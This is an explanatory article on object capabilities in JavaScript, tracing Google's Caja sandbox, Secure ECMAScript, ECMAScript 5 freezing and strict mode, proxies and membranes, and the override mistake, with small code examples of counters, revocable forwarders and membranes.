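# Object capabilities in web and blockchain platforms, from Caja to Hardened JavaScript

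## What is an object capability, and why was JavaScript hard to secure with it?

An object capability is an unforgeable reference to an object in a running program. The reference identifies the object and gives its holder the right to use it, and code without the reference cannot reach the object. Programmers use object capabilities to run code from several sources inside one program without giving each piece the powers of the whole program. The idea comes from operating-system research of the 1960s. Language designers took it up in the 1970s, and from about 2007 engineers at Google tried to bring it to JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. The idea later became the basis of Agoric, a blockchain platform.

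### How much authority does a weather widget need?

A portal page might show a user's mail, some news and a weather widget written by a stranger. The widget needs one rectangle of the screen to draw in and one web address to fetch the forecast from. The portal is the host, the program that runs untrusted code, and the widget is its guest.

The widget's authority is the set of effects it can cause, directly or through the objects it can call. Miller (2006), in his doctoral dissertation *Robust Composition*, separates authority from permission, which is only the right to invoke an object directly. In his example, Bob has no permission to write to a computer's password file, but Alice does, and she writes there whatever text Bob sends her. Bob therefore has the authority to write to the file. Similarly, a widget with no network access can still publish data if the host gives it a logging function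 that posts each message to a public page. Listing the objects the widget holds will not reveal this authority to someone who doesn't know what the logging function does. Miller left these notions informal, and ten years later Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, proposed exact definitions based on a small object-oriented calculus.

In 2007 most sites would have added the widget with a script tag, and it would have run with everything the portal had: the user's cookies, the mail on the screen and the connection to the portal's server. This is ambient authority, power that code has because of where or for whom it runs rather than because someone gave it that power. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for the right person. Desktop programs have ambient authority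 too. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro give the example of the card game Solitaire, which needs only a window, the player's clicks and perhaps one file for a saved game, but runs with all of its user's authority. It could search the user's email and sell the interesting parts without exploiting any bugs.

Under the contrary rule, least authority, each piece of code gets only the authority its task needs. How little that can be depends on how programs name things, as Miller and Shapiro show with two Unix commands that both copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` passes two names to `cp`, which must open the files itself, so it needs the power to open any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes them to `cat` already open. `cat` could therefore do this job without the user's full authority, although Unix gives it that authority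 anyway.

### The reference is the permission

Object-capability programming extends the `cat` style to every object in a program. There is no separate table of who may do what, because holding a reference is the permission. What the widget can do then depends on which references it can come to hold, and Miller counts four ways for an object to get one:

- **Initial conditions.** The object already held the reference when the program, or the analysis of it, began.
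- **Parenthood.** An object that creates another object holds the first reference to it.
- **Endowment.** A creator builds a new object with some of its own references inside. The portal can start the widget with a drawing surface and a forecast function, and such starting gifts are the widget's endowments.
- **Introduction.** An object that holds references to both the widget and the calendar can pass the calendar to the widget in a call.

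If no chain of references connects two groups of objects, no sequence of calls can connect them. If a single object bridges them, its code controls what passes between them. A reviewer can therefore concentrate on the short piece of portal code that starts the widget, and treat the widget as hostile. This guarantee doesn't cover covert channels, such as signalling through the timing of operations, which Miller and Shapiro set aside.

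Ordinary object-oriented languages come close to this model but don't fully meet it. C++ lets a program forge a reference by turning a number into a pointer. Java has static variables that unrelated objects can all change, so objects can interact without a reference between them. Miller and Shapiro observe that a program's security, unlike its functionality, depends on what the language makes impossible as well as what it makes possible.

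### A counter with two holders

A museum wants to know how many visitors are inside. One script runs the entrance gate and another runs the exit gate. The museum does not trust either script to do the other's job.

```js
function makeCounter() {
  var count = 0;
  return {
    up:   function () { count = count + 1; return count; },
    down: function () { count = count - 1; return count; },
    read: function () { return count; }
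  };
}

var visitors = makeCounter();
startEntrance(visitors.up);
startExit(visitors.down);
```

The variable `count` is local to that one call to `makeCounter`, so only the three inner functions can access it. The entrance script can add a visitor and read the new total. It cannot subtract one, because it has no reference to `down` and no other code will give it one. The two scripts are not perfectly isolated, though, because each can detect changes to the total, so they could signal to each other by changing it. Miller's 2010 slides, *From E to EcmaScript and back again*, use nearly the same counter, with Bob holding one function and Carol the other.

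Suppose the museum also wants a screen in the lobby that shows the total. It should not get `visitors`, which would let it change the count, so the museum makes a weaker object:

```js
var readOnly = { read: visitors.read };
startScreen(readOnly);
```

Attenuation means handing out an object that does less in place of one that does more. The weather widget is limited to a single address in the same way. The portal keeps its general function, which can request any address, and writes a small function, `getForecast`, that always requests the same address. It gives the widget only `getForecast`.

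Taking access back needs one more step, because a reference, once given, stays with its holder. The host gives out a forwarder instead and keeps the switch:

```js
function makeRevocable(target) {
  return {
    forward: function () { return target(); },
    revoke:  function () { target = null; }
  };
}

var link = makeRevocable(getForecast);
startWidget(link.forward);
// later, when the user closes the panel:
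link.revoke();
```

After the last line runs, the widget still holds `forward`, but calling it produces an error. If the widget has passed `forward` to an advertising script, that script loses access at the same moment.

David Redell described this pattern in 1974, yet researchers kept writing for decades that capability systems could not revoke access. Miller and colleagues concede that nobody takes away the capability itself, but the widget can no longer use it to reach the forecast, which is what the owner wanted. The pattern guards only one reference. If `getForecast` returned another object, the widget would hold that object directly and keep it after access to the forecast was revoked. A membrane prevents this by wrapping every reference that crosses a boundary. No scheme can take back information that the widget has already read.

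Both the patterns and the case for them come largely from Mark S. Miller and from E, a language for secure distributed programs that he and others began at a company called Electric Communities. The company released E as open source when its business plans changed. Miller credits the underlying model to a 1965 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn. He argued that security people had underrated it because they looked only at who holds which permission and ignored what the objects in between do. Sourcecrypto's web page about his work, *Mark Sam Miller*, also lists the three "agoric" papers of 1988, on computing organised like a market, which he wrote with K. Eric Drexler. By 2008 he was working on JavaScript at Google.

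### What stood in the way

The counter above is ordinary JavaScript and would have run in any browser of 2007, so Miller, Samuel and colleagues (2008) could report in *Caja* that a subset of the language was already an object-capability language. The security problems came from the rest of the language. Miller's slides rank ECMAScript 3, the version then in use, among the hardest object-oriented languages to secure, and the museum's counter shows why.

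The code's weakest point is the line `var visitors`. All scripts on a page shared one set of global variables, and a variable declared at the top level of a script joined that set. The exit script could therefore use `visitors.up` without being given `up`. A programmer who left out `var` inside a function could also create a global variable by accident. *Semantics and Security Issues in JavaScript* (Ducasse, Petton and colleagues, 2012) shows this with a one-line example.

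A host that avoided global variables was still vulnerable. Every array on the page inherited its methods from one shared object, `Array.prototype`, and any script could reach that object by writing an empty array. A widget could replace the method that adds items to arrays with one that also kept a copy of each item, and so collect whatever the portal's own code added with that method. Two scripts with no reference to each other could also exchange data through the shared object. The portal could not lock these built-ins. Microsoft's *ECMAScript, Mashups, and Security*, a late-2007 blog post by Pratap Lakshman, who worked on the company's version of JavaScript, observed that the language marked some of its own properties as read-only but gave programmers no way to mark theirs. Any script holding the whole `visitors` object could therefore replace its `up` function with a fake.

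The keyword `this` also leaked access to the browser's global object, `window`. Inside a function, the value of `this` depends on how the function is called. In `gate.open()`, it is `gate`. If a script copies the same function into a variable and calls it on its own, `this` is `window`, from which the script can reach the page and its cookies. Ducasse and colleagues describe a method that sets a value on its own object. When detached and called, it creates a new global variable and leaves the object unchanged. An attacker could get `window` itself by writing a function whose whole body is `return this` and calling it on its own.

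A host could not secure guest code just by scanning it and refusing any that used `this` or named a global variable. The function `eval` runs text as code, and a guest could assemble that text while running, after the scan. The constructor `Function` also ran text as code, and it was harder to hide because every function had a `constructor` property leading to it. The entrance script, holding only `up`, could write `up.constructor("return this")()` and receive `window`. Browser makers made the problem worse by adding their own properties to the built-in objects. According to Miller and colleagues, some had put `eval` on the object from which nearly all others inherit, and such additions often did not appear when a script listed an object's properties, so a host could not reliably find them.

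The last obstacle was the page itself. A browser represents a page as a tree of objects, the Document Object Model or DOM. Giving the widget the node for its rectangle, the natural way to grant it that space, would also give it access to the entire page. West (2008) pointed out in *Some Thoughts Regarding Caja* that a script can climb from any node to the whole document, and that the objects describing clicks and key presses carry dangerous references too. Unlike the others, this obstacle would have remained even if the language were repaired. Somebody had to build substitute DOM objects that gave the widget access to its rectangle and nothing else.

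### The browser's own answer

Browsers enforced the same-origin policy, which stops a script from one origin (roughly, a site's address) from reading or changing a document from another. But a script that a page loaded from elsewhere with a script tag counted as the page's own. The alternative was an iframe, a page nested inside another page, which keeps its own origin. Microsoft called the result an all-or-nothing model. In *Protection and communication abstractions for web browsers in MashupOS* (2007), Wang and Howell likewise argued that browsers offered only complete isolation or full trust, and that sites now needed something in between.

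An iframe was a reasonable fit for a plain weather panel, since it supplies a rectangle and access to the widget's own server. But the host page could not limit the widget to fetching one forecast, which was all it needed. The widget could send its server anything, including whatever the user typed into it. The host also could not easily let widgets work together. The typical mashup, a page combining programs and data from several sites, was a map of houses for sale, where clicking a listing has to move the map. If the listings and the map were in iframes from different origins, neither could call the other. Developers got around this with tricks such as storing data in the window's name while redirecting between sites. One developer also reported, in a reply to Lakshman's post, that nine small applications in an iframe were enough to slow Internet Explorer considerably.

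In May 2008 Microsoft's browser team described a supported way for frames to send each other messages in Internet Explorer 8. One reader of Lakshman's post saw a safety advantage in sending only text. If a portal calls a stranger's function directly and expects a string, it may get back an object that imitates a string, returns misleading results when the portal checks it for dangerous content, and then goes into the page with its real content unchecked. Plain text avoids this problem, but it cannot carry a reference, so the museum could not send `up` through such a channel. It would have to define a message for each power it wanted to share, such as "add one" for `up`, and write code to check who had sent it.

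Wang and Howell proposed new kinds of boundary for browsers, which browser makers would have had to adopt. Google's Caja project worked with existing browsers by translating untrusted JavaScript into a safe subset before the page ran it. Lakshman thought such efforts were valuable but local and limited, and wanted web standards to solve the problem for every browser.

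## How did Caja let a web page run a stranger's script?

Caja, whose name is Spanish for "box", grew partly out of a puzzle about drag and drop. In *Google Caja*, Ihab Awad recalls planning a browser in which a user could drop one object, such as a bagel shop, onto another, such as a map of the neighbourhood. The drop might give the map access to the shop, or the shop access to the map, and he could not decide whose list of permitted users it should change. He found his answer in a talk by Miller and two colleagues from HP Labs. Dropping an object passes a reference to it, so no list of permitted users is needed.

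After Miller moved to Google, he and Awad began working with Mike Samuel, who had a complete JavaScript parser and a prototype for adding extensions to Google Calendar. Awad added a tool that found patterns in parsed code and replaced them. With these parts, the team could rewrite a gadget before a page ran it. "Gadget" was the term then for a small program meant to be embedded in someone else's page.

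### One gadget in, one function out

Gadgets reached Caja as ordinary web content: HTML for the layout, CSS for the styling and JavaScript for the behaviour. The author of the weather widget might have written this:

```html
<style>.temp { color: navy; }</style>
<div id="panel" class="temp">Loading</div>
<script>
  var panel = document.getElementById("panel");
  var report = getForecast();
  panel.innerHTML = report.summary;
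</script>
```

The script uses two free variables, `document` and `getForecast`, which are names it never defines. In an ordinary page, the browser looks them up among the globals that all scripts share.

Caja's translator was a Java program that its authors called the cajoler. It returned cleaned-up markup and a single JavaScript function. Simplified, and with readable names in place of Caja's own, the function for the weather widget looks like this:

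```js
function (checks, imports) {
  var panel = checks.callMethod(imports.document, "getElementById", ["panel"]);
  var report = checks.callFunction(imports.getForecast, []);
  checks.write(panel, "innerHTML", checks.read(report, "summary"));
}
```

This function has no free variables, so apart from its own local variables, it can name only the two things that the portal passes to it. `checks` stands for Caja's run-time library, and `imports` is an object that holds the widget's endowments. If the widget's author had written `window`, the cajoler would have turned it into `imports.window`, which would hold only what the portal had chosen to put there. The `document` in `imports` is a substitute for the browser's real document.

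A portal with two gadgets calls two such functions and gives each its own `imports`. Miller and colleagues use the example of a module that shows the local weather and another that has access to the user's bank account. The two cannot communicate unless the portal gives both a reference to the same changeable object. They share the built-in objects, but Caja makes those unchangeable, so the weather module cannot tamper with `Array.prototype` to spy on the bank module.

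### Refusing some code and checking the rest

The cajoler first ran a static verifier, which checked the source code without running it and rejected any forbidden code it could detect. Some of the rules concerned names. JavaScript programmers often ended a property's name with an underscore to mark it as private, but the language didn't enforce this. Caja did, by allowing a name such as `total_` only after `this.`, inside the object's own code. It banned names ending in two underscores entirely. This kept gadgets from using Firefox's `__proto__` property, which would have let them make more objects of the same kind, and it reserved names under which Caja could hide its own records.

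The verifier could reject `visitors.total_` before the program ran, but it could not catch `visitors["total" + "_"]`, because the program builds that name only when it runs. The cajoler therefore inserted run-time checks that examined the finished name each time.

The same checks let Caja freeze objects, which programmers could not do in ECMAScript 3. Once Caja marked an object as frozen, any attempt by rewritten code to change it caused an error. The museum could freeze its `visitors` object, and a gadget holding that object could no longer replace `up` with a fake. The portal's own scripts had not gone through the cajoler, however, so the checks did not apply to them. Miller and colleagues accepted that Caja protected only the host and left the guest fully exposed to it.

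Caja let gadgets freely pass around functions that did not mention `this`. A function that did mention `this` could run only as a constructor, after the keyword `new`, or as a method of its own object. The old trick of calling `function () { return this; }` on its own to obtain `window` therefore failed.

The restriction also prevented a less obvious theft. Suppose a constructor stores a secret in `this.x_` and a function supplied by its caller in `this.value`. A hostile caller supplies `function () { return this.x_; }` and then calls `value()` on the new object. During that call `this` is the new object, so the function returns the secret. The function follows the naming rule, since `x_` appears only after `this.`. Caja prevented this by not letting the caller pass a function that mentions `this`.

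Caja banned the `with` statement. Inside `with (order) { total = 3; }`, `total` means a property of `order` if `order` has one by that name when the assignment runs, and otherwise a variable outside the block. A translator that has to decide which names are free before the code runs can't determine whether `total` is one of them.

Caja also banned `eval`. The most common use of `eval` was to turn text from a server into data, and Caja included a safe library for that. For text that was code, Caja provided `cajitaEval`, which translated the text before running it. The caller had to supply an `imports` object, just as the portal did for a gadget, so a gadget could run someone else's code with less authority than it had itself.

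`cajitaEval` accepted only Cajita ("little box"), which is essentially Caja without `this`. Cajita was so much easier to analyse and rewrite that its translator could run inside the browser. Its objects are written like the museum's counter. Miller and colleagues thought Cajita was a reasonable language for new code, but they kept `this` in full Caja because most JavaScript programmers were used to it and had plenty of old code that relied on it. Cajita's style also used much more memory, because every new object got its own copy of each function.

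### A document that ends at the gadget's edge

None of this dealt with the page itself. Because a script can climb from any real node to the whole document, Caja never gave a gadget one. In the arrangement that O'Reilly's *A Secure Approach* describes, the portal places the gadget inside a container, such as a `div`, and the gadget's script calls a sanitized version of the DOM, which can grant or deny each request. Adapting a powerful interface in this way is called taming. A toy version of a tamed node takes a few lines:

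```js
function tame(node, top) {
  return {
    parent: function () {
      return node === top ? null : tame(node.parentNode, top);
    },
    setText: function (text) { node.textContent = text; }
  };
}
```

Here `top` is the `div` that the portal set aside. A gadget can call `parent` to move up from its panel as far as `top`, where the next call returns nothing. The real node stays in a local variable that the gadget cannot reach, as `count` did in the museum's counter.

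Caja's real substitute had to cover far more of the browser's interface. When the widget set `innerHTML`, for example, the substitute had to clean the new markup before passing it to the browser. Caja gave forbidden tags harmless names instead of deleting them, so `<title>` became `<caja-v-title>`. *Caja Security Advisory 2019-06-06* (Reid, 2019) later disclosed that this renaming was a security hole. According to Google's description of Caja, it prevented gadgets from redirecting the page to a phishing site, stealing cookies, reading the browser's history or probing internal networks.

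Miller and colleagues compared this arrangement to an operating system. The gadget is like an ordinary program, and the tamed document is like a device driver, the trusted code that operates the hardware on the program's behalf. Host code like the tamed document has to maintain rules that are easy to break, so they advised portals to keep such code small and to write most of their services in Caja too.

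Because all the gadgets ran in one page, the portal could also let them exchange objects, which gadgets in iframes from different origins could not do. In the mashup of houses for sale, the map could give the listings gadget a function that moved the map, and the listings gadget would call it when the user clicked a listing.

### Letting the browser's engine do the work

The rewritten widget is longer than the original, and each of its property accesses and calls goes through an extra function. In their first draft, in January 2008, Miller and colleagues warned that the checks must not add too much overhead. Otherwise, portals would have little reason to write their services in Caja, and more of the host's code would stay in unrestricted JavaScript.

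ECMAScript 5, the fifth edition of the JavaScript standard, added a strict mode, which removed some of the language's most dangerous behaviour, and a built-in way to freeze objects. Browser engines could now do much of what Caja's inserted checks had done. Caja's developers built a version that ran strict-mode gadgets directly on the browser's engine, and this work became Secure ECMAScript, or SES. For older browsers, they kept a version that rewrote gadget code to imitate strict mode using only ECMAScript 3 features.

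Google let users of Apps Script, its service for automating Google's office programs, choose between the two versions. Google's *Enum SandboxMode* lists them as NATIVE and EMULATED, and EMULATED was the default until February 2014. The message index of *Google Caja Discuss*, the project's mailing list on Google Groups, shows that Caja's developers described the rewriting version as deprecated by April 2018.

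The native version didn't insert checks into each gadget, which saved running time and code. It is hard to say how much it saved, because Google's guide for script authors compares the speed of its sandboxes without giving timings. Strict mode changes the language but not the DOM, so both versions still needed a tamed document, which Caja's developers had to keep compatible with every browser.

### Who required Caja, and what did gadget authors have to change?

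In *Beyond SOP*, Nagra and Samuel (2010), who both worked on Caja, explained why a large site might force its developers to use it. They argued that the social network that gives outside developers the most authority will grow, but that a big network cannot trust those developers, police them, or predict every attack. If the network's own code sits between gadgets and the browser, the network can grant powers generously at first and cut them back later without breaking the interface that gadgets rely on.

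Yahoo launched its application platform on 28 October 2008, and Boulton (2008), in *Yahoo Open Platform Leverages REST APIs, SQL-Like Query Language, OAuth*, reported that all HTML, CSS and JavaScript on it would run through Caja. In mid-December Yahoo opened its start page, My Yahoo!, and Yahoo Mail to third-party gadgets. Ben Laurie, who co-wrote Caja's specification, wrote that Caja had "suddenly got 275,000,000 users", in a passage that Willison (2008) reposted. That is presumably the audience of the two services, not the number of people who had added a gadget. Most of that audience may also have encountered little gadget JavaScript at first. According to the announcement on OpenSocial's blog (2008), developers could use HTML and CSS in the small panel on the My Yahoo! page, while the JavaScript interface was for the gadget's full-page view.

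Yahoo's developers had to give up direct access to the document, its nodes and the objects that describe clicks. *Some Thoughts Regarding Caja* objected that this meant discarding "practically everything of practical use". In principle Caja gave most of it back in tamed form, but the substitute did not always behave like the original. In *Yahoo!/Google Caja Javascript Sandbox* (2009), the consultancy Metablocks complained that everything was supposed to work with Caja and OpenSocial but did not quite.

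Metablocks found that some developers preferred Facebook's FBJS, which gave them a limited set of JavaScript-like functions that worked. ADsafe took a third approach and checked a gadget's code without rewriting it. The checker either approved or rejected the code, and approved code accessed the page through a library of wrappers, which Politz and colleagues (2015) set out to verify in *ADsafety*. An ADsafe gadget had no inserted checks to slow it down, but its author had to avoid anything that the checker could not judge from the source alone. Caja left more of that work to its translator, in the hope that old code would need fewer changes.

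OpenSocial was a common programming interface for gadgets on social sites. By November 2008 it was on more than 20 sites, with a potential audience of over 600 million people. Yahoo combined it with Caja, and MySpace had also deployed an early version of Caja that year, but OpenSocial gadgets and Google gadgets, the kind that ran on Google's start page iGoogle, were usually sandboxed in iframes. It is unclear whether iGoogle ever required Caja. In September 2008 Willison found that a script inside an iframed gadget could still send the whole browser window to another address, a weakness Caja was meant to remove. A harmless-looking gadget could therefore lead its user to a phishing page.

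Google used Caja in Google Sites, its tool for building websites without programming. Site owners could add their own code in an HTML Box. According to Google's help page, quoted in jeffery_the_wind's (2012) discussion *how to add custom javascript to google sites*, the box did not support iframes, scripts could not create script, image or link tags, and the events that normally signal that a page has loaded did not work. He had hoped to use the jQuery library to resize his site's navigation bar, but code in one box could not interact with anything outside it, including other boxes. Site owners also could not load JavaScript from external files, according to *Add HTML, CSS and JavaScript*, a guide by Steegle, a firm that builds Google Sites. The editor checked the code as they typed and would not add it to the page until the errors were gone.

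Apps Script users could write web pages as front ends for their scripts, and until December 2014 Google ran the code in those pages only through Caja. Existing libraries caused trouble here too. In October 2013 a user called Happy Giraffe (2013) tried the demonstration page of iUI, a library for mobile websites. The page showed three links instead of one, and the browser reported that the operation "requires a TameWindow". Apparently, the library was written to use the browser's real window object, and Caja had given it a substitute.

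The most ambitious use of Caja, in Google's shared-document tool Wave, never became a product. Awad's team demonstrated a document containing a live gadget, which itself contained more of the document. Google cancelled Wave two days later. In Google Sites, each HTML Box was isolated from the rest of the page, so site owners had Caja's restrictions without the exchange of objects that distinguished it from an iframe.

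### Google returns to iframes

In December 2014 Google added a third sandbox to Apps Script, based on iframes. Ten months later, in *Google Apps Script*, Google product manager Gupta (2015) announced the end of both Caja versions. He wrote that the iframe could do more, made interfaces faster and allowed a wider choice of JavaScript libraries, but he gave no measurements. Google made the iframe the default for new scripts on 12 November 2015, then shut down the rewriting version on 10 December and the native one on 6 July 2016.

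Gupta expected that many scripts would need no changes, but some did. Google's *Migrating to IFRAME Sandbox Mode* told developers to make every link open in a new window or replace the whole page, and warned that browsers would now submit forms, which the Caja versions had prevented by default. Google's *HTML Service* explains that external scripts and style sheets had to load over an encrypted connection. The iframe version also did not work in Internet Explorer 9. These requirements were small compared with Caja's. An Apps Script page normally has one author and mainly needs to communicate with its own script on Google's servers, so it lost little when it could no longer share objects with its host.

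Google Sites followed. Google was replacing the product with a new version, and in December 2017 it let users of that version embed their own HTML and JavaScript (Google, 2017). The new Sites puts this code in an iframe. Steegle told its customers that the feature was "far better" than the old HTML Box because it was less restrictive and could load external files. Google (2018) announced that it would upgrade all remaining HTML Boxes in the classic version by 30 June 2018 to improve performance and security. The announcement mentions neither Caja nor the technology that replaced it.

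Caja declined quickly after its main users left. In a January 2020 thread about its performance on the Google Groups list, one participant wrote that "the broad conclusion is not caja". Google then announced that it would archive the project on 31 January 2021, after which it would accept no changes, not even security patches. It admitted that it had not kept Caja up to date with research on web security and that its own engineers and outside researchers had reported several vulnerabilities as a result. Some programs still contained Caja after that. In August 2021, Tenable's *CVE-2021-32798* (2021) listed a critical flaw in Jupyter Notebook, a popular data analysis tool that relied on an outdated copy of Caja to clean its input.

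Google advised people who used Caja to clean HTML and CSS to switch to its Closure toolkit, which Google itself used in Search, Gmail, Docs and Maps. Closure offered sanitizers and support for browser defences against injected scripts. These were meant to keep strangers' scripts out of a page, so they could not replace Caja for sites that had used it to let those scripts in. In November 2023, *Closure Library going into Maintenance Mode* (Hicks, 2023) announced that Google would retire the toolkit's main library within nine months.

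## What did this work change in the JavaScript standard?

By the time Google archived Caja in 2021, browsers had built-in versions of several features that Caja's developers had once had to imitate. TC39, the Ecma International committee that writes the JavaScript standard, had added them to the language, partly at those developers' urging. In *JavaScript: The First 20 Years*, Wirfs-Brock and Eich (2020) report that Miller and Douglas Crockford sat in the working group for ECMAScript 5 while Miller was building Caja and Crockford was building ADsafe. Pratap Lakshman, who had wanted web standards to solve the problem for every browser, edited that edition with Allen Wirfs-Brock, and it came out in December 2009.

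Existing pages had to keep working, so the group could fix only behavior that few pages relied on. It could also add new functions or offer stricter rules to code that opted in.

### Frozen objects and strict code

Miller and Crockford wanted a host to be able to lock an object before handing it to a stranger's script. ECMAScript 5 let programmers make a property unwritable, and also unconfigurable, which stops other code from deleting or redefining it. A guest could still attach new properties, though, either to override something the object inherited or to leave a message for another guest. The group therefore gave every object a switch that blocks new properties and that no code can reverse. `Object.freeze` does all of this in one call:

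```js
"use strict";
Object.freeze(visitors);
visitors.up = fake;        // error
visitors.note = "hello";   // error
visitors.up();             // still counts a visitor
```

The last line works because `count` is a local variable, not a property. Freezing is also shallow, so if `visitors` had a property holding another object, that object would stay changeable until the museum froze it too.

Miller also proposed that the name of each setting should state what it allows, and that anything a programmer leaves out should be forbidden. Wirfs-Brock had hoped that programmers would create objects by listing their properties in a call to `Object.create`, but few did, because the second rule made them spell out three settings for every ordinary property.

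Strict mode stopped functions from leaking the global object through `this`. In a strict function called on its own, `this` is `undefined` instead of `window`, so a host can prevent the leak by accepting only strict code. The expression `up.constructor("return this")()` still returned `window`, because `Function` creates non-strict code unless the source text contains a `"use strict"` directive. SES therefore replaced both `eval` and `Function` at startup.

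Strict mode had purposes beyond sandboxing. Brendan Eich, who created JavaScript, noted that it also stopped `eval` from adding variables to the code that called it. He warned developers to test old code carefully before switching it to strict mode, since some of it would still run but behave differently.

Another repair applied to all scripts, without an opt-in. A setter is a function that runs when code assigns to a property, and attackers had begun installing setters on `Object.prototype`, from which nearly all objects inherit. If the setter's name was `secret`, any script that later wrote `{ secret: "password" }` gave the password to the attacker. ECMAScript 5 made object literals like this one create their properties directly, ignoring inherited setters. This could break old pages, but browser makers accept that risk for a security fix.

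Miller's 2010 slides ranked ECMAScript 3 among the hardest object-oriented languages to secure and ECMAScript 5 among the easiest. SES replaced Caja's translator with a start-up script of about three kilobytes and a simple verifier, and added no runtime overhead.

Crockford proposed a TC39 group to design a secure dialect that would not have to support old pages. The Secure ECMAScript group met four times in 2008 and 2009, and the committee then dropped the idea of a separate dialect. Some of the group's ideas survived in the plan for the following edition. In July 2009, TC39's goals included support for "a statically verifiable, object-capability secure subset".

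### Proxies, weak maps and promises

That edition, ECMAScript 2015, added three features with roots in capability programming. A proxy is an object that runs functions supplied by the programmer, called traps, when code reads, writes or calls it. *Proxies*, by Van Cutsem and Miller, introduced the interface for JavaScript. A WeakMap is a table that attaches a value to an object without keeping that object in memory. By 2010 SES already installed an imitation of WeakMap that Miller described in his slides as leaky. That year, the committee listed proxies and weak references together in its themes for the new edition and gave hosting guest code as one of their purposes.

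Capability programmers deserve less credit for promises, which are objects that stand for results not yet available. Barbara Liskov and Liuba Shrira described promises in 1988, and E was one of several systems that used them. Promises do help a host that deals with code it doesn't trust. If the portal gives the widget a callback, the widget can call it twice, or in the middle of the portal's own work. A promise settles only once, and its callbacks wait until the running code has finished. Miller's slides also proposed an operator, `!`, for sending a message to an object on another machine and getting a promise back, but JavaScript did not adopt it.

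### Building a membrane

Suppose that `getForecast` returns a report object with its own `refresh` function. The portal now needs a membrane, because the revocable forwarder guards only `getForecast` itself. The first step is a proxy that does the forwarder's job:

```js
const guarded = new Proxy(() => {}, {
  apply(dummy, self, args) {
    if (!open) throw new Error("revoked");
    return getForecast(...args);
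  }
});
```

The `apply` trap runs whenever the widget calls `guarded`. The next step is to wrap the result as well, and then anything the widget gets from that result. Arguments need wrapping too, because they carry the widget's objects to the portal:

```js
function makeMembrane(root) {
  let open = true;
  const toGuest = new WeakMap();
  const toHost = new WeakMap();

  function cross(value, there, back) {
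    if (value !== Object(value)) return value;   // text, numbers
    if (there.has(value)) return there.get(value);
    const wrapper = new Proxy(() => {}, {
      get(dummy, name) {
        if (!open) throw new Error("revoked");
        return cross(value[name], there, back);
      },
      apply(dummy, self, args) {
        if (!open) throw new Error("revoked");
        const passed = args.map(arg => cross(arg, back, there));
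        return cross(value(...passed), there, back);
      }
    });
    there.set(value, wrapper);
    back.set(wrapper, value);
    return wrapper;
  }

  return {
    proxy: cross(root, toGuest, toHost),
    revoke() { open = false; }
  };
}

const link = makeMembrane(getForecast);
startWidget(link.proxy);
// later, when the user closes the panel:
link.revoke();
```

When the widget requests a forecast, the real function runs and returns the real report, but `cross` gives the widget a wrapper. Reading `refresh` from that wrapper produces another wrapper. After `link.revoke()`, every wrapper throws an error when the widget reads from it or calls it. If the widget had given the portal a callback, the portal would have received a wrapper for it, and the widget would receive a wrapper for any object the portal passed to the callback.

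The two WeakMaps keep track of object identity. Without them, two requests for the same report would produce different wrappers, and a report the widget handed back would reach the portal wrapped twice. An ordinary table could also track identity, but it would keep every object that had ever passed between the portal and the widget in memory. V8's *Weak references and finalizers* explains that using an object as a WeakMap key does not stop the engine from reclaiming its memory.

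This toy version works only for objects that don't use `this`, such as the museum's counter. It lets the errors that functions throw pass through unwrapped. It also limits how long the widget has access, but not how much access it has. The widget can still follow `constructor` from the wrapped function to reach a wrapped `window`, which works until the portal revokes it. A membrane therefore depends on something like SES to replace `Function`.

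The code builds the proxy on a dummy function so that the membrane can handle frozen objects. JavaScript guarantees that a frozen property always reads the same, and the engine enforces this for proxies by comparing the trap's result with the object the proxy was built on. A membrane always returns a wrapper, so if it built its proxy directly on a frozen report, reading an object from that report would fail. The dummy has no frozen properties, so the read succeeds.

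Participants on the committee's mailing list repeatedly brought up membranes while debating these rules. In *Membranes, unmediated access to objects through Object.getPrototypeOf* (2012), Van Cutsem addressed a worry that a guest could get past a membrane by requesting a wrapped object's prototype. He said that even a carelessly written membrane without a dummy would not leak the real prototype, because the engine's check would throw an error. In *On revoking access to the target of a proxy* (2012), David Bruant complained that the dummy would have to keep any permanent properties that a guest had already seen, even after revocation released the real object.

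The toy membrane's single flag stops every wrapper at once, but the wrappers still keep the real objects in memory. JavaScript's built-in revocation releases the object behind a proxy, but it works on only one proxy at a time. In *Mass Proxy Revocation*, Vincent points out that a membrane may have thousands of proxies and proposes a way to revoke them together.

Membranes have uses beyond security, which probably helped the case for proxies. Van Cutsem gives the example of a web framework that watches for changes in an application's objects so it can redraw the screen.

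### The override mistake

Freezing the built-in objects stops a widget from tampering with `Array.prototype`, but it also breaks innocent code:

```js
"use strict";
Object.freeze(Object.prototype);

const visitor = {};
visitor.toString = () => "visitor 12";   // error
```

Normally the last line gives `visitor` its own `toString` function and leaves `Object.prototype` unchanged. *Questions about `writeable` with extended classes*, a forum thread, traces the failure through the standard. The engine looks for `toString` on `visitor`, doesn't find it, and then finds a read-only property on the prototype, so the assignment fails. In non-strict code it fails without an error, which can be harder to debug. Writing `{ toString: () => "visitor 12" }` works because literals create their properties directly.

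Wirfs-Brock defended the rule as intentional. He argued that a prototype's properties are parts that all its children share, and that a child does not need its own copy of a part it cannot modify. In his reply, *Feedback on "Read-only Override Prohibition is [not a mistake]"*, Bruant accepted that this was the intention but doubted that it suited JavaScript. Most people who freeze prototypes call the rule the override mistake. Miller said his biggest disappointment as a committee member was failing to fix it in time for ECMAScript 5.

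Existing libraries often make such assignments. A mailing-list thread, *Object.freeze(Object.prototype) VS reality* (2015), began with a developer who had to choose between freezing `Object.prototype` and using popular packages. Caja worked around the problem by replacing built-in properties with getters and setters, where the setter put the assigned value on the inheriting object. Miller agreed that this was ridiculous. TC39's repository for a later proposal called Stabilize describes the mistake as the greatest deterrent to high-integrity programming in JavaScript, and reports that some systems gave up freezing their built-ins because of it.

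The committee has tried to fix it for the whole language, but had to give up when it found existing code that accidentally depended on the rule. Some code identifies built-in objects by trying to overwrite the label that names their type and catching the error. If the assignment succeeded, the code would treat a special object as a plain one. Stabilize's champions (TC39's word for the members who carry a proposal) know of no production code that relies on the rule on purpose. They would prefer a general fix, but propose letting programmers avoid the problem on chosen objects.

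### From Realms to ShadowRealm

A host still has to combine these features into a sandbox to confine guest code, since none of them does so alone. Since 2014, Miller and others have asked TC39 to build more of the sandboxing into the language.

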